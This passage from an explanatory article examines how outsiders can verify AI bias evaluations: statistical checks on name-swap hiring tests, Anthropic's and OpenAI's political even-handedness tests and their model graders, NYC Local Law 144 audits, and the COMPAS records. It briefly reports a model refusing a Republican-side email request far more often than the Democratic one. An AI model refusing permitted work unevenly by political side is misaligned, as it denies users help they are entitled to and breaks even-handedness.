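With a significance threshold of 5%, a test on an unbiased model has a 5% chance of finding bias. For 14 independent tests on unbiased models, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of Gao and colleagues' findings in favour of Black names fail this stricter threshold, because the p-value was 0.019 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other seven pass, as does GPT-3.5's preference for White names. Outsiders can make this correction only if they know how many comparisons the testers ran, including those with no significant result.

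Morla and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the mistake, which they had made themselves. They compared six groups, took the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and divided it by the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they treated as substantial bias in an early draft of their paper. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are, so the ratio would average about 2.25 with no bias. A fair comparison would set the distance between the six groups against the spread of six identical runs.

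### What a result of no bias rules out

Before relying on a clean result, a reader should know how small a gap the test could have detected. As a rule of thumb, the smallest gap that McNemar's test will catch four times out of five is

2.8 × √(share of pairs with different decisions / number of pairs)

In the example, 9% of pairs had different decisions. At that rate, the smallest detectable gap depends on the number of pairs as follows.

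| Pairs | Smallest gap the test will usually catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 4,000 | 1.3 points |
| 16,000 | 0.7 points |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-5.4 mini is informative because 24,024 pairs were enough to usually detect a gap of half a point. Morla and colleagues had only 12 or 24 sets of matched profiles for each kind of decision, and they estimate that they would need about 50 to detect even a moderate effect reliably.

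Some testers count failures instead of comparing rates. Suppose an auditor treats a pair as a failure if changing the name moves the score by more than 10 points, and finds no failures in 300 independent pairs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of 1%, which would affect about 10 of the retailer's 1,000 applicants. In general, a tester who finds no failures in *n* pairs cannot confidently rule out a rate of about 3 / *n*, so getting that limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 pairs without a failure.

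The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor reached 300 by running 12 pairs 25 times each, she has only 12 independent cases, and finding no failures in 12 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Even with enough cases, the limit applies only to applications like the ones she sent.

Bias can also work through parts of an application that a test of names leaves unchanged, as with the penalty for employment gaps. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, each group's selection rate hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from the remaining text.

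### What a name signals besides race or sex

Employers and language models may associate the name Latoya with a poorer family than the name Emily, so a difference in how they treat the two names could reflect class as well as race. This problem is worse with the most racially distinctive names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by the sociologist Gaddis, who found that people link a name less strongly to a race if it is common among that group's highly educated mothers. Testers who choose the names that most clearly signal "Black" will therefore tend to choose ones that also signal less education.

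Bertrand and Mullainathan checked their own data for signs that employers were reacting to class. They used birth records to estimate how educated the mothers of children with each name were. If class explained the gap, names linked to less educated mothers should have drawn fewer callbacks within each race, but those names tended to draw slightly more. A better address also did not help Black applicants more than White ones. Both results count against a pure class explanation, though the comparison between names was rough because they sent only about 70 résumés for each man's name and 200 for each woman's.

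That evidence is about employers in 2001, so it doesn't establish how language models interpret names. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their test, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their guesses about social class correlated with race. The researchers therefore treat any gap they find as a response to everything the name suggests. Asking a model what it associates with a name doesn't solve this problem, because *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that a model's association of a name with high status is a poor predictor of its decisions.

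The distinction may not matter much to a rejected applicant named Lakisha, who loses the interview either way. It matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem, and to anyone who takes a test of names that finds no bias as proof that race makes no difference. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice. The prompts signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. Black and White users got nearly the same advice on average when names signalled race, but their advice often differed when dialect or a plain statement did, so a test using only names would have missed most of the differences. On legal questions, some signals led GPT-5.2 to answer Black users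 more favourably than White users, and others had the opposite effect.

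## What outsiders can check at each level of disclosure

A developer that publishes a single percentage leaves out the two counts an outsider would need for McNemar's test. Outsiders can check more as the developer adds its method, then the test items and grading instructions, then every answer the model gave. With live access to the model, they can run their own tests.

The political bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published five weeks apart in late 2025 show how much more outsiders can check with each level of disclosure. Both companies used their own models to grade the answers.

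### The score alone

Anthropic's test asks a model for help with opposite sides of an issue, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. A grader compares the two answers, and the score is the share of pairs in which it finds them similarly helpful. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

By October, Anthropic's even-handedness score was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site checked five Anthropic pages and could not find how many prompt pairs the new run used, what graded the responses or the margin of error. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "slightly more even-handed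 on political prompts" than Opus 5 but gives no figure.

An outsider can still use the overall score to estimate how many pairs were uneven. The 2025 test had 1,350 pairs, so if Anthropic used all of them again, a score of 99% leaves about 14 uneven pairs. These might be split equally between left and right, leaving no overall lean, or they might all favour the same side, which would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 tests if the pairs were independent. Even then, the lean would be only one percentage point across the whole test, but it could be much larger on a particular topic. The 2025 test had nine pairs per topic, so a model could fail every pair on abortion and still score 99%.

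OpenAI also ran its grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and published an estimate that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If 1 response in 100 is political, and all the biased responses are among them, up to 1% of political responses could be biased.

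OpenAI did not publish what share of its traffic is political. Anthropic has published some figures for Claude, which at least suggest a range. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day. The table shows how much bias would be consistent with OpenAI's estimate if ChatGPT had the same political share as Claude.

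| Political share of responses | Where the share comes from | Highest possible rate of bias in political responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51% | US Claude.ai conversations about elections or voting, autumn 2026 | 2% |
| 1% | Assumption | 1% |
| 5.75% | US Claude.ai conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues, autumn 2026 | 0.17% |
| 10% | US Claude.ai conversations touching on politics, Election Day 2026 | 0.1% |

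These conversations took place a year later with a different product, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows that the answer could vary twentyfold depending on a number OpenAI left out.

OpenAI also didn't report its sample size. To rule out a rate of 0.01% with any confidence, it would need about 30,000 responses, all unbiased. If 1 in 100 were political, that sample would include only 300 political responses. OpenAI also didn't say what score counted as biased. Its scale runs from 0 to 1, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero, so it must have chosen a cutoff.

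### The method

Anthropic's 2025 post gives scores for six models. The middle column below converts each score into a number of pairs. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

| Model | Even-handed | Uneven pairs, out of 1,350 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | about 41 | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 54 | Its own |
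| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | about 68 | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 81 | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | about 149 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 459 | Its own |

As the last column shows, the Claude models had the system prompt from Claude.ai, which told them to be balanced on political questions, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available, and it acknowledges that they can make an appreciable difference. Some of Sonnet 4.5's five-point lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from the instructions. Someone who saw only the scores would not know this and would conclude that Claude is more even-handed. Gemini, though, got the best score without a system prompt.

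The method also shows that there are fewer independent cases than the number of pairs suggests. Anthropic made 1,350 pairs by combining 150 topics with nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. The nine pairs on gun control share a topic, just as 25 applications from Emily share a name, so they shouldn't be counted as nine separate cases. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score of 95% would be about 1.2 points either way. If a model treated all nine pairs on a topic alike, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The true margin is probably in between. Anthropic seems right to treat the top four models as about equal.

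A third problem is that the score can miss a small lean that runs through the whole test. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives the grader three options: answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. The software counts a pair as even-handed if the grader assigns the third option a probability above 0.5. Suppose that on every pair the grader put 60% on "similarly helpful" and 40% on "the left-wing answer is better". The model would score 100%, despite a slight lean to the left in every pair.

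OpenAI described its method in less detail. It wrote five prompts on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers. OpenAI gives "worst-case" scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and puts the GPT-5 models about 30% below their predecessors. Nobody can convert these scores into Anthropic's percentages. GPT-5 did best on OpenAI's test, which covered only OpenAI's models, but came fifth of six on Anthropic's, and both results could be accurate.

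OpenAI's results are more informative than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI broke them down by the slant of the prompt. It reported little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Anthropic's main score has no such breakdown, although its grader has to pick the better answer whenever it rates a pair uneven.

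### The test items and grading instructions

OpenAI's finding about charged liberal prompts may mean that the models are easier to sway from the left, or that OpenAI wrote more provocative prompts for that side. An outsider would have to read the prompts to tell which, but OpenAI published only ten of them, five about the southern border and five about family values.

The ten published prompts differ in more than political slant. In the mildly liberal prompt about the border, the user asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while in the mildly conservative one, the user asks for the biggest costs of an open border. The first user wants the other side's motives explained and the second wants material for their own side, so a fair model might well answer them differently. The other 490 or so prompts may be better matched, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Outsiders cannot rebuild the grader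 either, because OpenAI published its instructions without the text under each of the five forms of bias.

Anthropic's prompts are all public, and people soon criticized them. In a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, one anonymous reader complained that the prompts "feel like exam questions" and that people ask about politics in much angrier terms. OpenAI's results give this complaint some support, because its models were close to objective on calm prompts but less so on charged ones. Anthropic's models would probably score lower on angry prompts.

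The same reader reported that some pairs set a true claim against a false one, for example on whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election legitimately. A model passes if it argues both sides equally well, and is likely to fail if it argues the false side weakly or declines to argue it. When grading arguments, the grader is also instructed to look at the evidence in each answer, including statistics and expert testimony, so an honest model will tend to produce uneven answers where one side has better evidence. That standard may suit someone preparing for a debate but not someone who wants the facts. Because the prompts are public, critics can leave out the pairs they object to and see whether the scores change.

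Public items also let outsiders catch plain mistakes. Besides even-handedness, Anthropic measured how often a model acknowledges opposing views. It first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, then corrected this to 35% eleven days later. The correction moved Sonnet from behind Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%) to just ahead of both, though still well behind Opus 4.1 (46%). Anthropic did not explain in its change log what went wrong or who noticed.

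An outsider who had only the score or the method would have had no reason to doubt the 28%. If she had the prompts and the grader's instructions, she could have rerun the test, and a seven-point difference over 2,700 answers is far too large to be due to chance. A rerun requires 2,700 answers from each model and 6,750 grades across the three measures. If she cannot see the grader's probabilities, she has to ask it to name an option, as Anthropic did when it used GPT-5 as a second grader, and her scores may then differ slightly from the published ones.

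Developers can train on public test items, so an outsider who sees Claude's score rise from 94% to 99% in a year cannot tell from the scores whether the model became fairer in general or only on those prompts.

### Whether to trust the grader

Anthropic's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the six models under test. There is little sign in the results that it favoured its own answers or those of Opus 4.1, another Claude model, as it ranked Gemini and Grok above both.

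To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mark answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models are substantially more consistent than people.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most pairs are even-handed. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed but picked them at random, they would still agree on

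0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the graders cover. For 92% agreement it comes to

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.55

which is the value Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Statisticians usually call that moderate. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, it was 0.76. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and considers human agreement the better yardstick. But the human figure has the same weakness, and if the raters also found about 90% of pairs even-handed, their 85% was barely better than chance.

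If the graders disagreed on 8% of pairs over the full test, they would disagree on 108 pairs, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 are only about 40 pairs apart. The graders probably disagreed less about the best models, since the largest gap between their results was for Llama 4. Anthropic explains in an appendix to its post that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only stated that the issue is complex and that people disagree. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4's 66% therefore partly reflects Claude's stricter standard, and a reader who cares only about refusals and glaring differences might prefer GPT-5's standard.

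Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' overall scores for the six models. Because one model scored so far below the rest, the correlation could be that high even if the graders ranked the top four quite differently.

Agreement between models does not show that they are right, because two language models trained on much the same text could miss the same slanted phrase. Anthropic gives no figure for how often its grader agreed with people, or how often conservative and liberal raters judged the same pairs alike. OpenAI checked its grader against its reference answers as it refined the instructions, but published no agreement rate.

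### Every answer

An outsider who had all 2,700 answers from a model, with their grades, could settle most of these questions with little effort. She could count how many of the uneven pairs favour each side and check whether they cluster on a few topics. She could ask conservatives and liberals to read the same answers, or try a different grader, without querying the model again. She could also have caught the mistaken 28% by adding up the grades. Anthropic's documentation points readers to files with the topics, the prompts and the grader's instructions, but describes no file containing the models' answers.

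*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should routinely publish results like these. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the results down, they found that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the same program would have scored much higher.

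A political score also depends on the mix of cases. Anthropic gives all its pairs equal weight, so an obscure topic counts as much as abortion. It concedes that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. If outsiders had the individual results, they could apply their own weights.

Burnell and colleagues ask testers to break results down by any feature likely to affect performance, design tests that vary those features systematically, release the result for every item, and release the items themselves with labels. This was far from normal practice when they wrote. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They warn that outsiders increasingly have to take published figures on trust as tests grow larger and more expensive to repeat. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for generative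 AI and regard data on individual items as essential to any rigorous science of evaluation.

One reasonable objection is that labelling every item takes work. Another is that with 150 topics, any model will look bad on some by chance, so Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also accept that privacy sometimes prevents release, which is a serious obstacle for hiring records but hardly one for answers to political prompts that a company wrote itself. A more likely reason for withholding results, which they also mention, is that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems.

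Even when a developer publishes a full set of answers, it chooses which run they come from. Anthropic warns that scores may vary between runs by somewhat more than its margins of error, so a developer could raise its score by releasing only the best of several runs.

### Live access

Anyone who can query the model can rerun the test to see whether they get the same score. They can also ask questions that the developer did not think of or preferred not to ask.

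The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 mirror-image pairs of prompts and gave them to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the day of Anthropic's October announcement, using graders from outside Anthropic. One grader, Qwen3.8-27B, rated Sonnet even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated both even-handed on 35. These results are compatible with a true rate of 99%, but 35 out of 36 is also compatible with 90%. Because the test used few prompts, and different ones from Anthropic's, it neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's score.

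The site learned more by repeating single questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of a "neighbor email" in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 50. Because this was only one request out of many, the result is a reason to test Luna further but does not establish a general lean.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports a larger test that The Washington Post ran in June 2026. The Post asked several chatbots' models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. According to AInauten's summary of the same title, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on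 political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%.

Opus 4.7 had scored 95% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test two months earlier. The two results can be reconciled because the tests measure different things. Anthropic mostly asks the model to help with one side and then the other, and compares the quality of the responses. The Post asked a question and noted which side's arguments appeared in the answer. A model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question. A thirty-word answer has little room for both sides, though Gemini usually included them. Even full disclosure of Anthropic's test could not have revealed what the Post found, because Anthropic's data did not contain that information.

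A tester with live access may not see what ordinary users see. The Post queried the models through their APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. The API doesn't include the instructions about political balance that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so a tester has to add them herself, using the text Anthropic publishes. In April 2026 Anthropic was also working with three outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations.

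Even with live access, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published estimate of 0.01%, because it depends on what people ask ChatGPT and only OpenAI has those conversations. OpenAI could not release them without exposing its users, but it could publish how many responses it sampled, how many were political, and the score at which it counted a response as biased.

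## What published audits and case records show about systems that judge people

Only an employer can see how its hiring tool treats real applicants, but New York City requires employers to publish a summary of how such tools treat different groups. In a Florida case about predicting crime, journalists obtained and published the individual records. Those records let outsiders check far more than a summary would, and one of them eventually found a mistake the journalists had made.

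### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that rely on software to screen applicants in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

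The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio. A tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and still comply with that law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which collected 116 audits published under the law, criticises this measure because employers set their own cutoffs. The retailer in the earlier example interviews the top 200 of its 1,000 applicants. If 250 of 500 women and 250 of 500 men score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But the top 200 could still be 50 women and 150 men, which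 would give a ratio of 0.33.

### Reading a posted audit

HackerRank sells online programming tests to employers, along with a system that flags candidates for suspected cheating. HackerRank (2024) posted an audit summary that gives this system an overall "PASS". The audit's selection rate is the share of candidates the system does not flag.

| Group | Candidates | Not flagged | Posted impact ratio |
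|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,732 | 79.8% | 1.000 |
| Women | 2,112 | 78.4% | 0.982 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,127 | 86.0% | 1.000 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 0.971 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 0.900 |
| Black or African American | 1,070 | 76.2% | 0.866 |

Every ratio is well above 0.8, but the same figures mean that the system flagged 23.8% of Black candidates and 14.0% of Hispanic candidates, a rate 1.7 times as high for Black candidates. When most people in every group get the good outcome, the ratio of good outcomes stays close to 1 even if the bad outcomes are very unequal. The summary also doesn't report how many candidates had actually cheated, so a reader can't tell how many flags were false or whether false flags fell more heavily on one group.

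The posted numbers also contain errors. Dividing 0.762 by 0.860 gives 0.886, not the posted 0.866. A second table, which splits candidates by both race and sex, lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women with identical selection rates. That makes 1,614 Black candidates, but the table above has 1,070. Asian candidates do about six points better than White candidates in the table above and about six points worse in the second, probably because somebody swapped the labels in one of them. An outsider can see these contradictions but would need HackerRank's records to find out which figures are right.

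HackerRank ran the test itself in May 2023, on candidates from November 2022 to February 2023. In July 2024 the auditor, BABL AI, judged the testing and the paperwork against BABL AI's own criteria. "PASS" means that HackerRank met those criteria, some of which concern HackerRank's internal committees and risk assessments. BABL AI states that it did not certify the system as free of bias, and it takes no position on whether the law covers the system.

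Other audits are weaker. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined did so. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which will show roughly equal treatment of every group whatever the tool does. Cen and Alur point out that even auditors who use real records may leave out particular periods, provided the published summary discloses this.

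### How pooling hides bias

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, and the rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose employers X and Y use the same tool for different jobs.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 for women |
| Employer Y | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 for men |
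| Pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1 |

Both employers fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but both could post the pooled audit, which shows a ratio of 1. A woman applying to X would learn nothing about her chances there from that audit.

Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose X selects 10% of each sex from 300 women and 100 men, and Y selects 40% of each sex from 100 women and 300 men. Together they select 70 of 400 women and 130 of 400 men. The pooled ratio is 0.54 only because more of the women applied to X, which selects a smaller share of its applicants.

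Readers of a posted audit often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these audits shared many identical figures. The most likely explanation is that all four employers used the same pooled analysis, but the researchers could not confirm this.

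### Employers that post nothing

New York City keeps no register of audits, so readers have to search each employer's website. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

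The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If the retailer says that its managers give the model's score the same weight as work experience, it need not audit the model, but a competitor that gives the same model's score slightly more weight would have to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, falls outside it or has no such tool.

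The published audits are probably also more favourable than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would not meet that threshold. Several auditing firms also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the reason is not publicly known.

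Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Under the law, publishing is therefore riskiest for employers with bad results, which are the results the public would most want to see.

In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, assembled a year later, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. The reports in Wright and colleagues' sample contained about 30 ratios each, since auditors split applicants by sex, by race and by both. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons involving race, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

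### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

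The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. So the regulator relied on outsiders to find the audits it was supposed to police. Timko and Schmidt, whose own firm sells bias audits, add that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It cited limited resources and declined to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about. That leaves a large gap, because an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to complain.

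Enforcement may now be tightening. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale warned companies that the department has more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises employers to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks. More inspectors could catch employers that post nothing or publish contradictory figures. But the summary that employers must publish under the present rules can still hide bias by pooling data.

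### The COMPAS records

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a person who has been arrested will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the model secret. The program scores each defendant from 1 to 10 based on a survey of more than 130 questions, and courts have used these scores in their decisions.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the program. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), four ProPublica staff had built a dataset for an outside audit of racial bias. They used public-records requests to get the scores of more than 11,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores to jail and prison records and to any new arrests up to the end of March 2016.

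ProPublica treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as likely to reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people, and put its data and analysis online.

Northpointe replied with an analysis of the same data and defended the scores as unbiased. Among defendants with high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had gone on to reoffend, so a high score meant a similar chance of reoffending for both groups. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had left out the program's overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups.

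ProPublica and Northpointe could each reproduce the other's figures, so their argument quickly moved from the facts to what counts as bias. That could not have happened if either had published only its percentages.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed the same year that the two findings are connected. Her paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, contains this identity:

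FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend. Northpointe relied on this measure.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program rated high-risk. ProPublica relied on this one.

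The identity follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people, 1,000 × p reoffend, and the program correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates of reoffending, and the program works equally well for both by Northpointe's measure. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

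| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a person in group B who will never reoffend. If the program lowered group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of that group's high-risk ratings correct, it could catch only 26% of the group's reoffenders. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can equalize the false positive rate, the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and the share of reoffenders caught, unless the program never wrongly flags anyone.

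In Broward County, Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending than White defendants, and COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, roughly 72% against about half of White ones. Both differences widened the gap in false positives. ProPublica was right that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and Northpointe was right that a high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure, while a judge interpreting a high score will care more about Northpointe's.

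The records don't show why the base rates differed, because they cover arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate how often Black defendants reoffend compared with White defendants. A score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would then be unfair in a way that neither side's figures could show.

### The error in ProPublica's data

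For three years researchers used ProPublica's file to test new definitions of fairness, and it became perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. Then Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of defendants by COMPAS screening date and found that everyone in the two-year file whom the county had screened after 1 April 2014 had reoffended.

ProPublica's arrest data ended around 1 April 2016, so it could confirm that defendants had gone two years without reoffending only if they were screened by around 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped defendants screened later who did not reoffend, but kept 998 who did. Removing those 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows how the correction changes the figures for each group.

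| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| High-risk ratings that were right (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The error does not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect them. Northpointe's measure is worse in the corrected data, where 48% of all the people COMPAS rated high-risk did not reoffend, up from 39%. Northpointe had based its defence on the same faulty file without noticing the error.

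Barenstein could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published a row for each defendant, with dates. A summary in the style of Local Law 144 would have given the totals without the records needed to check them. But the file had been public for three years by the time he found the mistake, and Northpointe and many academics had worked with it. Publishing records lets outsiders look for errors, but finding one may still take years.

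### When the prediction itself is the problem

The worry about using arrests to measure crime has a well-documented parallel in medicine. A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and others examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the future cost of each patient's treatment, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

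Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses. The system therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

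An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have approved this algorithm, since spending on Black patients was lower. The bias appeared only when researchers compared the scores with records of how ill the patients were. Outsiders therefore need data on the outcome that people care about as well as the outcome the developer chose to predict, and an organisation can publish that data only if it has collected it.

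The case supports the advice of Kleinberg and colleagues, described earlier, to examine what a developer trained its algorithm to predict. Anyone who knew that the target was cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to state who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal. Local Law 144 requires none of this. A hiring tool that predicts which applicants a company's past managers would have liked could have an excellent impact ratio, and readers of its audit would not learn that it was copying those managers' preferences.

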